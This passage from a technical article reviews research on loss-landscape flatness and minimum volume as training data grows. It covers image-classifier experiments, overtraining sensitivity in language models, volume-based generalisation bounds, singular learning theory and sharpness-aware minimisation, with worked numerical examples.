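So far the comparisons have been between networks in one landscape. Fan and colleagues also compared networks that were each in the landscape of their own training set. On the image datasets, the minima that training found became smaller as the training set grew, and they did so at a regular rate. Since the volume estimate is effectively the largest radius raised to the power $n$, the number of parameters, they describe the trend in terms of that radius:

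$$\log V\approx n\log r_{\max},\qquad r_{\max}\propto D^{\alpha}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of training examples, and $\alpha$ is a negative constant that depends on the network and the dataset.

For the fully connected MNIST network, $\alpha$ is $-0.1835$. Going from 60 images to 60,000 multiplies $D$ by 1,000, so it multiplies the radius by $1000^{-0.1835}$, or about 0.28. Each doubling of the training set shortens the radius by about 12%. The estimated volume scales as the radius raised to the number of parameters, which is 235,146, so the same thousandfold increase in data multiplies the volume by roughly $10^{-129{,}000}$.

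The table gives the exponents for five networks and the share of the radius that would remain after a thousandfold increase in data. To save computation, Fan and colleagues did not measure the landscape of the full dataset for the convolutional networks, so their remaining radius is an extrapolation.

| Network | $\alpha$ | Radius remaining | Test accuracy with 0.1% of the data | Test accuracy with all the data |
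|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.18 | 28% | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | 55% | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR10, fully connected | −0.34 | 10% | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | −0.23 | 20% | 23.0% | 75.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | −0.37 | 8% | 63.9% | 88.2% |

On both MNIST and CIFAR10, the convolutional network was more accurate and its radius shrank less. Fan and colleagues suggest that when a design suits the task, the landscape from a small dataset is already closer to the one from unlimited data, so adding examples changes it less. The comparison only works within a dataset, because the Fashion-MNIST network was far more accurate than either CIFAR10 network, yet its radius shrank the most.

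The exponent also depends on how the radius is measured. When Fan and colleagues lowered the loss threshold from 0.1 to 0.01, the exponent for the fully connected MNIST network went from −0.18 to −0.26. Without filter normalisation it was −0.09, almost the same as for the convolutional network with normalisation. Changing the measuring procedure can matter as much as changing the architecture. The radius still shrinks as the dataset grows, by a roughly constant factor for each tenfold increase. This trend covers three orders of magnitude, and it is unclear whether it continues beyond them.

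Fan and colleagues considered whether such a law could help an algorithm find the better minima without the extra data by searching for minima of the right size. It can't, because it gives the size of each minimum in the landscape where training found it, not the size the same minimum would have in a small-data landscape. Small size is also a poor guide to generalisation. Adding a few wrongly labelled images shrank the minimum much more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones, which suggests that most sharp minima generalise badly.

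### Where the pattern breaks down

The swiss roll and arithmetic modulo 97 gave different results. Fan and colleagues computed the smallest landscapes for these tasks from 20 swiss roll points and 188 modular sums. In both, the minimum from the small training set again had the largest average volume, but for the swiss roll, only minima from intermediate amounts of data were clearly smaller. In larger landscapes, the minimum found by training on the landscape's own dataset was sometimes smaller than minima from even larger training sets. Neither task showed a power law.

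In those larger landscapes the flat minima hypothesis is right, since the network trained on more data has the larger minimum and generalises better. The volume hypothesis now has a problem, because training ended at a smaller minimum although a larger one existed. Fan and colleagues reply that total volume is what matters, so training could usually end at a small minimum if there were enough small ones.

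This reply may be correct, but nobody has counted the minima, and without a count it could be used to explain away almost any result. A simpler reason to give the exceptions less weight is that the measurements are noisy. Networks that differed only in their random seeds varied in volume about as much as networks trained on different amounts of data, except on the image tasks, where the differences between dataset sizes were much larger than those between seeds.

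Another exception is a case where adding data made a given minimum larger, although in nearly all the experiments it made the minimum smaller. To find this case, Fan and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST and CIFAR10 in which some classes were much more common than others. They then measured the volume of these networks' minima on a small subset with equal numbers from each class, and added images until they had restored the original imbalance. The volume grew as they added images. They describe the setting as contrived, but it shows that the shrinkage is not a mathematical necessity.

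### Checks on the image results

The networks trained on more data also trained for longer, which might have caused the difference. An epoch is one pass through the training set, so in the same number of epochs a network trained on 60,000 images processes a thousand times as many examples as one trained on 60. If longer training made minima small, the minima of the 60-image networks should shrink a great deal when training continues.

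Fan and colleagues tested whether training time explains the difference in volume by training on MNIST for 5,000 epochs. The volumes changed only slightly, and the test accuracies for the smallest and largest training sets were 66.8% and 97.6%, almost the same as before. The exponent became somewhat steeper, at −0.21, so longer training did not narrow the gap in volume between small and large datasets. Training time is therefore an unlikely explanation on MNIST, but it can't be excluded for modular arithmetic, where volumes shrink considerably during long training on a fixed dataset.

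The choice of optimiser doesn't seem to explain the result either. With plain SGD in place of AdamW, the minima were generally smaller, but they still shrank as the dataset grew, with an exponent of −0.14. Adding a third hidden layer to the MNIST network left the exponent at −0.18.

Differences in confidence are harder to rule out, because scaling up a network's output scores can make it look flatter. Andriushchenko and colleagues standardised the scores for this reason. Fan and colleagues varied the threshold, the normalisation, the optimiser and the length of training, but not the scale of the scores, so some of the difference in radius might reflect how confident the networks were. Lowering the threshold tenfold did not change the order of the minima, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out this explanation.

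The networks were also small, and some classified poorly by current standards, especially the fully connected one on CIFAR10. The study is a preprint, but its code and random seeds are public, so other researchers can rerun it. Its central finding is more reliable than the exact exponents because it depends only on the ranking of two very different minima.

### Volume and sensitivity in language models

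Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Training normally uses most of the text only once and never brings the loss on it close to zero. Fan and colleagues' method doesn't suit models that generalise well at a high loss, and the team leaves open whether its findings extend to language. Researchers have instead studied the sensitivity of language models, meaning how much a model's predictions or loss change when its parameters change by a given amount.

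The shrinking volume that Scherlis and Belrose measured for Pythia 31M is one example. They compared checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training, on 20 passages of text totalling about 11,000 tokens. The volume dropped rapidly at first, then fell smoothly and roughly exponentially. They had expected a decrease because a model that has learned more should take more bits to describe.

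This resembles the MNIST result, where a model trained on more data had a smaller volume around it when measured on a small, fixed sample. But in a run like this, the amount of data and the length of training increase together. The volume around the image network also fell during training, even though its set of pictures was fixed, so a falling volume doesn't show that new data caused the fall.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained separate small models from scratch, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of text. They then added random noise of a fixed size to each model's weights and measured its perplexity, a score based on the loss that is lower for better predictions. Before the noise was added, models trained on more text always had lower perplexity. But the noise also raised their perplexity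 more, at every noise level they report.

Perplexity after the noise therefore followed a U-shape as the amount of training text increased. At first, extra text improved the model more than it increased the damage from the noise. Beyond some amount of text, the added damage was greater and the noisy model got worse. With larger noise, the model started getting worse at a smaller amount of text.

Springer and colleagues explain the U-shape with a simple model, a two-layer linear network that learns the features of a task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Suppose that the network has $d$ inputs and outputs and that the noise on each weight has variance $\gamma^2$. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ removes $\sigma^2$ from the error. But the network now has weights that carry this feature, and noise in the weights next to them adds about $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ to the error.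 The net change is

$$\left(2d\gamma^2-\sigma\right)\sigma .$$

With $d=100$ and $\gamma=0.05$, the term $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 removes 4 from the error and adds 1 through the noise, so it is worthwhile. Learning a feature of strength 0.2 removes 0.04 and adds 0.1, so the noisy network would do better without it. In this model, sensitivity grows because the network has learned more, including details that matter little to its accuracy. The task stays the same and only the training time changes. More data would have this effect to the extent that it leads a network to learn more features.

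The same problem can arise when developers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a narrower task. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it was about 2% worse on several standard tests. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

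### More data or a lower learning rate

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate fell during training, so the later checkpoint had both more data and a lower learning rate. A low learning rate can increase sharpness by itself, because gradient descent with steps of size $\eta$ can settle in a minimum only if the curvature is below $2/\eta$. Lowering $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.01, for example, raises this limit from 20 to 200, which lets training settle in sharper minima.

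Some training schedules separate the two effects because they keep the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only at the end. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) tests sensitivity with quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. This shifts most of the weights slightly and usually raises the loss. In SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, the error from quantisation rose early in training, stayed roughly constant for about 10 trillion tokens, and then rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall.

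Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained their own model with 160 million parameters, lowering the learning rate after different amounts of text, from 12 billion to 100 billion tokens. The quantisation error was similar at the end of every run, although the longest used about eight times as much text as the shortest. The error rose slightly while the learning rate was constant. This suggests that the amount of data affects the error, but much less than the learning rate does. They argue that earlier studies, which had blamed the amount of data, did not control for the learning rate schedule.

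Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same timing with a measure closer to flatness. They added random noise to checkpoints of five open models and recorded how much the predictions changed. This sensitivity increased over training in all five. In the two models with a phase of constant learning rate, SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, it stayed level until the learning rate fell and then rose steeply. From that point, SmolLM3 also lost more of its general abilities when fine-tuned. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate, and not the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining, though they say their evidence is partly correlational and can't prove the cause.

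A falling learning rate could also explain the controlled experiments by Springer and colleagues. Every run ended with a learning rate of zero, but they used a cosine schedule, which spreads the decrease over the whole run. A run with 32 times as much text therefore also spends many more steps at low learning rates, and the length of that phase matters. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Watts, Li and colleagues trained models with 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens and varied only how long the final decrease lasted. The models lost the least performance in fine-tuning when the decrease took up 5% of training, the shortest period they tried, although 20% gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning.

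Watts and colleagues also found that, for the same amount of text, a higher peak learning rate made models more robust to fine-tuning, even where it made them slightly worse before fine-tuning. The schedule alone can therefore change sensitivity considerably. With a standard cosine schedule, their models also became more sensitive as the amount of text grew. These results fit both explanations, and a direct test would have to vary the amount of text while keeping the number of steps at each learning rate the same.

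Sensitivity can fall during training. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, tracked the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian in models with 93 and 170 million parameters. The eigenvalues were very high just after the first update and then fell quickly, so early in training the landscape became flatter as the models saw more data. Later, while the learning rate was constant, flatness depended mainly on batch size, and smaller batches led to flatter regions.

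*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports an increase in sharpness, whereas Zhou and colleagues found a decrease. In a GPT-style model trained at a constant learning rate, sharpness rose until it reached the limit of stability and then fluctuated around it. The two findings may be compatible, because Zhou and colleagues used the plain Hessian, while the other measure adjusts the curvature for the separate step size that AdamW gives each parameter. If sharpness soon reaches a limit set by the learning rate, training on more text at the same rate should change it little, as in the long constant phase of SmolLM3.

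None of these studies repeats the MNIST comparison with language models. Doing so would require models trained on different amounts of text that all fit the same small sample almost perfectly. The learning rate seems unlikely to explain the MNIST result, though these studies raise that possibility, because Fan and colleagues used PyTorch's default AdamW settings, which keep the learning rate constant.

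## Why more data changes which minima are large

On the image datasets, a larger training set led to a smaller minimum and a more accurate network. A one-parameter classifier shows how more data can have both effects. Its inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and it puts those above a threshold $t$ in class 1 and those below it in class 0. The true threshold is 0.5, and the $n$ training examples are evenly spaced, at $(k-0.5)/n$ for $k=1,\dots,n$.

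With 10 examples, the two nearest to the true threshold of 0.5 are at 0.45 and 0.55. Every threshold between them fits the training set, so the consistent thresholds span 0.1, which is their volume in this one-dimensional parameter space. A threshold $t$ misclassifies only the numbers between $t$ and 0.5, so its error rate is $|t-0.5|$, which averages 2.5% over the consistent thresholds. With 100 examples, the nearest two are at 0.495 and 0.505, so the consistent thresholds span 0.01 and their average error is 0.25%. Ten times as much data divides both the volume and the average error by ten.

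### What a new example removes

Suppose we add an eleventh example at 0.52, belonging to class 1. The thresholds between 0.52 and 0.55 misclassify it, so they are no longer consistent with the data. They made up 30% of the consistent volume. The remaining 70% classifies the new example correctly, so a threshold drawn at random from the original consistent volume would have had a 70% chance of doing so.

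The same holds for any network. Let $V(S)$ be the volume of the parameter settings that classify every example in $S$ correctly. When an example $x$ with label $y$ joins the training set, the settings that remain are those that also give $x$ the label $y$. Therefore

$$\frac{V(S\cup\{(x,y)\})}{V(S)}=\Pr\bigl[f_\theta(x)=y\bigr],$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network's classification and $\theta$ is a random draw from the settings that fit $S$. The share of consistent volume that survives a new example equals the chance that a randomly drawn consistent solution gets it right. *Learning from Minimum Entropy Queries in a Large Committee Machine* uses this relation to choose training examples, since the most informative input is one that splits the consistent volume in half. Ten such choices would narrow the consistent thresholds to a span of about 0.001, whereas ten evenly spaced examples leave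 0.1.

If the new example is random, the average share of consistent solutions it removes equals their average error rate. With ten evenly spaced examples, that is 2.5%. Nine in ten new examples fall outside the gap between 0.45 and 0.55 and remove nothing, while the rest remove 25% on average.

Over a whole training set, the surviving shares multiply and their logarithms add up. If $e_i$ is the chance that a random consistent solution gets the $i$-th example wrong just before it joins the training set, then

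$$\ln\frac{V_0}{V_n}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\ln(1-e_i)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i,$$

where $V_0$ is the volume before any data and $V_n$ the volume after $n$ examples. As the solutions improve, each new example costs less log volume. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues bounded the learning curves of such random draws in terms of information gain, which here is minus the logarithm of the surviving share.

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) proved in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* that, for large training sets, the average drop in log volume per example is proportional to the average error. The constant of proportionality is 1 if the chance of an error doesn't vary too much from one new example to another. In the threshold problem with ten examples, the errors concentrate on a few inputs, so the average drop of 0.031 is larger than the error rate of 0.025.

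### How the ranking changes

The survival rule also applies to any part of the consistent volume, such as a group of similar solutions or the region around one minimum. Each part loses volume at a rate that depends on how often its members are wrong, so parts whose members generalise well lose less.

A sharp solution can therefore rise in rank without becoming any flatter. Suppose the threshold classifier has two training examples, 0.1 in class 0 and 0.52 in class 1. The flattest solution is the threshold halfway between them, 0.31, which can move by 0.21 in either direction before it misclassifies a training example. Its error rate is 19%. The true threshold, 0.5, makes no errors but is sharp, because it can move up by only 0.02.

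After we add a class 0 example at 0.45, the threshold at 0.31 no longer fits. The flattest solution is now 0.485, which can move by 0.035 and has an error rate of 1.5%. The true threshold is exactly as sharp as before, but its tolerance is now more than half that of the flattest solution, up from a tenth, because the much flatter solutions no longer fit the data.

In a large network the volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, but the ranking can still change quickly. In an invented example, group A has a volume of $10^{-100}$ and its solutions are right on one new example in ten, the same as guessing among ten classes. Group B has a volume of $10^{-150}$ and its solutions are right on 63% of new examples. A search that picks solutions by volume would almost certainly end in group A. Each example added to the training data removes the solutions that get it wrong, leaving a tenth of A and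 63% of B, so the ratio of B's volume to A's grows by a factor of 6.3. B overtakes A after 63 more examples. After 100, A has a volume of about $10^{-200}$ and B about $10^{-170}$, which makes B about $10^{30}$ times as large.

This calculation assumes that accuracy within each group stays constant. If a group contains better and worse solutions, the better ones survive more often, so the group's average accuracy rises and its volume falls more slowly. Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues based a theory of learning curves on this kind of selection in *Exhaustive Learning* (1990). They worked through a simple logic problem for a collection of networks with two-valued weights. They also showed that average accuracy after any number of examples depends only on how accuracy is distributed across the collection before learning starts.

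Suppose that one network in a million has an accuracy of 99% and all the others 50%. After 10 training examples, about one in a thousand of the networks that fit all of them is good, and a network picked at random from those is right about half the time. After 20 examples, nearly half are good, and average accuracy is about 73%. After 30, all but about one in 800 are good, and average accuracy is 98.9%. The extra data doesn't change any of the networks, but it rules out nearly all the bad ones.

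### From solutions to measured minima

The survival rule counts every setting that classifies the whole training set correctly. The volume of a minimum includes only settings in the region around one trained network whose average loss is below a threshold. A minimum can therefore grow when data is added. For example, if the threshold is 0.1, a setting with an average loss of 0.12 on 60 images lies outside the minimum. If its average loss on 60 more images is 0.02, its average over all 120 is 0.07, and it lies inside. Fan and colleagues note that adding data could never enlarge a minimum if the loss were summed over the examples instead of averaged.

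The ranking also changed more abruptly in their experiments than in the example with groups A and B. As they added images, the minima generally kept the same order by size until one vanished. They found no clear trend in how fast minima shrank before vanishing, and those from larger datasets sometimes shrank faster at first.

Minima probably vanish so suddenly because doubling the dataset is typically enough to push the trained network itself above the loss threshold of 0.1. When a network misclassifies an image, it gives the right label a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that image is at least 0.69. The network trained on 60 MNIST images misclassifies about 32.5% of new ones. If another 60 images are added, it will get about 16% of the combined set wrong, so its average loss will be 0.11 or more. Some nearby parameter settings may still fit, but the volume estimate starts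 from the trained network, so the estimate drops to zero. The networks from larger training sets stay below the threshold because they have already trained on the added images.

The measured volumes also shrink too much to represent the total volume of solutions. When the training set grew from 60 to 60,000 MNIST images, the estimated volume of the minimum that training found fell by about 129,000 orders of magnitude. If solutions only guessed among the ten digits for each new image, their total volume would fall by about one order of magnitude per image, or about 60,000 in all. If they had learned something, it would fall by less.

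The comparison is rough because low average loss and zero errors are different conditions. The estimator may also exaggerate the shrinkage, because it depends mostly on the narrow directions and new data creates more of them. If some of the difference is real, then with more data the solutions must lie in many more separate minima, or in parts of the low-loss region that straight lines from the trained network don't reach. In either case, the size of one minimum would be a poor guide to the quantity the survival rule describes.

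### Bounds that use the total volume

Total volume gives an upper limit on error. Let $P(S)$ be the probability that randomly drawn weights fit all $n$ training examples, and draw one of the solutions that do. For problems with two classes, Valle-Pérez and Louis proved that its error rate $\epsilon$ satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon)<\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln n+\ln\frac1\delta+\ln\frac1\gamma}{n-1},$$

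except with probability $\delta$ that the training set was unlucky and $\gamma$ that the draw was. When the error is small, the left side is close to $\epsilon$, so the limit is roughly $\log(1/\text{volume})/n$. The theorem that Wilson cites uses the weight of a single model, whereas this one adds up the weights of all the models that fit.

The reason for this form is easiest to see with guess and check, which takes $1/P(S)$ draws on average to find a network that fits the training set. Pakman and colleagues describe this as choosing from a list of about $1/P(S)$ candidates, however many parameters the network has. As in the proof by Buzaglo and colleagues, a candidate with an error rate above $\epsilon$ has a chance of at most $e^{-\epsilon n}$ of fitting all $n$ examples. Once $\epsilon n$ exceeds $\ln(1/P(S))$, we should therefore expect the list to contain fewer than one candidate that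 has an error rate above $\epsilon$ and still fits every example.

The limit improves with more data if $\log(1/\text{volume})$ grows more slowly than $n$. With $\delta=\gamma=0.05$, the error is below 38% if 1,000 examples leave a volume of $10^{-200}$, and below 13% if 10,000 examples leave a volume of $10^{-600}$. The limit falls because the exponent has only tripled while the amount of data has grown tenfold. With random labels, each example removes half the volume on average, so the exponent grows in proportion to $n$. A volume of $2^{-n}$ gives a limit of about 50%, the error rate of guessing, however large the training set is.

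Measured learning curves often follow a power law, in which the error falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. Valle-Pérez and Louis showed that $\log(1/\text{volume})$ then grows as $n^{1-\alpha}$, so their limit on the error falls at the same rate as the error. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a hundred times as much data multiplies $\log(1/\text{volume})$ by ten and divides both the limit and the error by ten.

They tested this on 19 network designs and five image datasets, merging the classes of each dataset into two. They estimated the probability of a set of labels using a Gaussian process, a kind of random function that approximates the behaviour of a very wide network with random weights. This avoided having to draw weights until a network fitted thousands of images. They then trained ordinary networks to zero training error. As the training set grew, the limits fell at close to the same rate as these networks'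 test errors. The limits also rose, as expected, when the researchers replaced more of the labels with wrong ones.

The gap between the limit and the test error varied with the design, and the approximation behind the volume estimates appears to introduce systematic errors. The theorem applies to random draws, not trained networks. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite evidence that trained networks behave much like random draws, but Peleg and Hein found a large difference between them on very small training sets. Since the volume estimate doesn't involve the optimiser, the limit can't show which training method works best.

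### Bounds that grow with the dataset

Many other bounds use the size of the weights instead of volume. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether such bounds fall as the training set grows. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, using SGD with one example per step. To make the networks comparable, they stopped training each one once it classified 99% of its training images correctly by a fixed margin.

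The test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, but the bounds rose at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the error fell to 37% of its earlier value while the bounds became almost five times as large. The bounds contain a factor of $1/\sqrt n$, which shrinks with more data, but they multiply it by quantities that grew with the dataset. The distance between the starting and trained weights grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and a product of the layers' weight sizes grew roughly in proportion to $n$.

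Using a different reference point instead of the starting weights wouldn't have helped much. When Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same starting weights on different samples of data, the distance between their final weights also grew with sample size. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the failure depends partly on the training settings. One possible explanation is that a network's margins are unusually wide just around its training points, but *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) found no strong evidence for this.

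Nagarajan and Kolter blame the method of proof, uniform convergence, which requires a guarantee to hold for every network in a class at once. They constructed problems in which gradient descent generalises well but every such guarantee is useless. Even if the class contains only solutions that gradient descent finds, all with a test error of at most 1%, the best upper bound on test error that uniform convergence can give is at least 99%. The decision boundaries in these problems are simple overall but have tiny irregularities that depend on the training set.

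The volume bound avoids this difficulty because it applies only to a typical consistent solution. It also counts functions rather than weights, and Valle-Pérez and Louis proved that this never makes bounds of this kind worse.

Some bounds based on flatness do include the amount of data. One that Valle-Pérez and Louis review, by Neyshabur and colleagues, applies to a network with weights $w$ after adding noise of size $\sigma$ to each weight. It limits the gap between the noisy network's expected loss and the original network's training loss to

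$$\text{average rise in training loss}+4\sqrt{\frac1n\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\right)}.$$

At a flat minimum, $\sigma$ can be large before the first term rises, and a large $\sigma$ makes the second term smaller. But the second term can still be large if the weights are large or there are few training examples. In experiments, this bound followed the test error as the number of training examples changed, though Valle-Pérez and Louis think it is probably too high to indicate the error's actual size. This result supports a version of the flat minima hypothesis that accounts for training set size.

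### The free-energy formula

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. Its free-energy formula combines fit and volume in a single score. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, give the score for a basin after $n$ examples as

$$F_n\approx nL+\lambda\ln n .$$

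A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every parameter setting and updates it with each example. The resulting probability of each basin is proportional to $e^{-F_n}$, where $F_n$ is the basin's free energy, so basins with lower free energy are more probable. $L$ is the average loss per example at the lowest point of the basin.

The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes how fast the basin narrows towards the bottom. The volume of the region where the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its lowest value is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. If the loss is quadratic in all $d$ directions, the region's width in each direction is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ is $d/2$. It is lower if the parameters can change in some directions without any effect. In the two-weight network $f(x)=w_2w_1x$, the perfect solutions form a curve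 and the low-loss region is a band around it. Only the width of the band shrinks with $\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ is $1/2$ rather than $d/2 = 1$. Rescaling the weights can change the width of the band but not the exponent, so $\lambda$ avoids the objection that Dinh and colleagues raised against curvature.

The threshold classifier has $\lambda = 1$, because the thresholds with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ span an interval of width $2\varepsilon$. Its consistent volume shrinks as $1/n$, so $\log(1/\text{volume})$ grows as $\ln n$, as the formula predicts for $\lambda = 1$ and zero loss. Even a basin with a perfect solution loses volume this way, but a basin with a positive $L$ also loses log volume in proportion to $n$.

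The table compares a broad basin that doesn't fit perfectly with a narrow one that does. In each row, the basin with the lower free energy is more probable.

| Examples | Broad basin: $L=0.1$, $\lambda=5$ | Narrow basin: $L=0$, $\lambda=50$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 230 |
| 1,000 | 135 | 345 |
| 3,700 | 411 | 411 |
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 461 |

With 1,000 examples, the broad basin is about $10^{92}$ times as probable as the narrow one. The two are equally probable at about 3,700 examples, where $0.1n=45\ln n$. With 10,000 examples, the narrow basin is about $10^{254}$ times as probable as the broad one. Cullen and colleagues describe such a switch at a critical sample size as a phase transition, like water freezing at a certain temperature.

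This resembles what Fan and colleagues found on the image datasets, but only qualitatively. The formula becomes accurate as $n$ grows, and it leaves out terms that may matter with 60 images. The image experiments also kept the loss threshold at 0.1, whereas the threshold in the Bayesian calculation shrinks as $n$ grows. That calculation counts the loss once for every example, so the settings that matter are roughly those whose average loss is within $1/n$ of the minimum, or about 0.017 for 60 examples and 0.000017 for 60,000.

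With a fixed threshold, the $\lambda\ln n$ term has no direct counterpart, and minima shrink only because the added images change the shape of the landscape. Under the power law that Fan and colleagues measured, $\log(1/\text{volume})$ also grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size, but this similarity doesn't let us infer $\lambda$ from their results. The formula describes which basin a Bayesian learner would favour, and gradient descent may favour a different one.

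### When the examples are representative

The amount of data also affects whether flatness is a sign of good generalisation, because relative flatness predicts the generalisation gap only if the training examples are representative. Petzka and colleagues define the examples as representative if the network's average loss over small clouds of points, one around each example, is nearly equal to its expected loss on new data.

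In the threshold problem with training examples at 0.1 and 0.52, the flattest threshold was 0.31. Clouds that extend 0.02 on each side of the examples cover 0.08 to 0.12 and 0.50 to 0.54, but all the classifier's mistakes lie outside them, between 0.31 and 0.5. Wider clouds would reach some of these points, but the cloud around 0.52 would then extend below 0.5 and contain both classes. With ten evenly spaced examples, clouds that extend 0.05 on each side cover every possible input, and each contains only one class. The flattest threshold is then 0.5, the correct one.

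If the clouds shrink to single points, the average loss over them becomes the training loss. Lack of representativeness then accounts for the whole generalisation gap, and flatness for none of it. Han and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a network puts the training examples of each class into tight, well-separated clusters but sends the test examples to the wrong clusters. Such a network can still be very flat on its training set. *FAM* (2023), which uses relative flatness as a penalty during training, also assumes that the data are representative.

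Petzka and colleagues tested their other condition, that labels stay the same when features shift slightly, on artificial data, varying the distance between the classes. For each distance they drew 100 datasets of 500 examples and measured how strongly relative flatness correlated with the generalisation gap. The correlation was stronger when the classes were further apart, and it disappeared when labels were no longer constant around the examples.

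Representativeness depends on the network as well as the data, because the clouds can lie in the feature space of one of its layers. Two photographs of the same kind of object may differ in most of their pixels but have similar features. A network with suitable features may therefore need fewer training examples to cover the range of new ones. This fits the smaller change in radius that Fan and colleagues measured for convolutional networks.

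Calculating representativeness exactly requires knowing how new data will be distributed. Petzka and colleagues approximated it by fitting a model of the data distribution to one part of the training set and checking it on the rest. On their artificial data, this estimate and relative flatness together came close to the true generalisation gap.

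## What sharpness-aware minimisation adds

Most evidence on flatness comes from networks that happened to end at flat or sharp minima. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) comes closer to an experiment because it changes training to favour flat minima while keeping the dataset fixed. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*.

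SAM looks for parameters $\theta$ where even the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ is low:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L(\theta+\delta).$$

Finding the worst change $\delta$ exactly would require a separate search at every training step, so SAM uses the slope instead. For small changes,

$$L(\theta+\delta)\approx L(\theta)+\delta^\top\nabla L(\theta),$$

and among all changes of length $\rho$, the one that raises the right-hand side most points along the gradient: $\delta^*=\rho\,\nabla L(\theta)/\|\nabla L(\theta)\|$.

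We can work through one step by hand for the two-weight network $f(x)=w_2w_1x$ with loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. Let the weights be $(2,\,0.6)$, and let $\rho$ and the learning rate both be 0.1.

1. Compute the gradient at the current weights. It is $(0.12,\,0.40)$.
2. Move a distance $\rho$ uphill along it, to $(2.03,\,0.70)$.
3. Compute the gradient there. It is $(0.29,\,0.83)$.
4. Go back to the original weights and subtract the learning rate times this second gradient, which gives $(1.97,\,0.52)$.

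Ordinary gradient descent would have moved the weights to $(1.99,\,0.56)$. SAM's gradient is more than twice as long, and a slightly larger share of it falls on $w_1$, the large weight that makes the nearby minimum sharp. Over many steps the weights become more equal, drifting along the curve of perfect solutions towards $(1,1)$, the flattest of them. Every point on that curve computes the same function, so here SAM lowers the sharpness without improving the predictions.

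Each SAM step needs two gradients and therefore costs about twice as much as an ordinary one.

To first order in $\rho$, SAM adds a penalty of $\rho\|\nabla L(\theta)\|$ to the loss, but this penalty is zero at an exact minimum, however sharp. SAM avoids sharp minima because of how it behaves near them. With a learning rate of 0.01 and $\rho=0.05$, a parameter with curvature 100 ends up jumping between 0.05 and −0.05, which keeps the loss at 0.125. With curvature 1, the jumps are about 200 times smaller and the loss is practically zero. Ordinary gradient descent would settle in either minimum. SAM isn't guaranteed to avoid sharp minima, however, and Schliserman and colleagues constructed a smooth convex problem in which it converges to one.

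### Gains in accuracy, then and now

Foret and colleagues reported that SAM improved accuracy on a range of image tasks. On ImageNet, it lowered the error rate of a 152-layer network from 20.3% to 18.4%. The gains were far larger with wrong labels. When they randomly changed 80% of the training labels in CIFAR10, test accuracy was 77.9% with SAM and 26.2% without it. SAM also found flatter minima, as intended. In one network, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the end of training was about 24 with ordinary training and 1.0 with SAM.

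SAM has since become a standard method for training image classifiers, and researchers compare newer variants against it. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) proposes a variant that sets the size of the uphill step by how much the loss rises rather than by a fixed distance. It beat SAM by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR100 and by 0.7 to 0.8 points on ImageNet. The variant's inventors reported these margins themselves, but they are similar in size to many of the gains SAM brought.

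Outside image classification, the results vary. *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that SAM made nearly all the tested models better at telling synthetic speech from real speech. One model's equal error rate (the error rate at the setting where the false-alarm and miss rates are equal) fell from 5.82% to 3.39% on one test set. The gains were smaller for the W2V-XLSR model, perhaps because pretraining had already given it robust features.

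SAM often makes language models perform worse. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers to predict web text. Held-out loss was typically higher with SAM than with AdamW throughout training, even though SAM used more computation per step.

### A flatter minimum or more data

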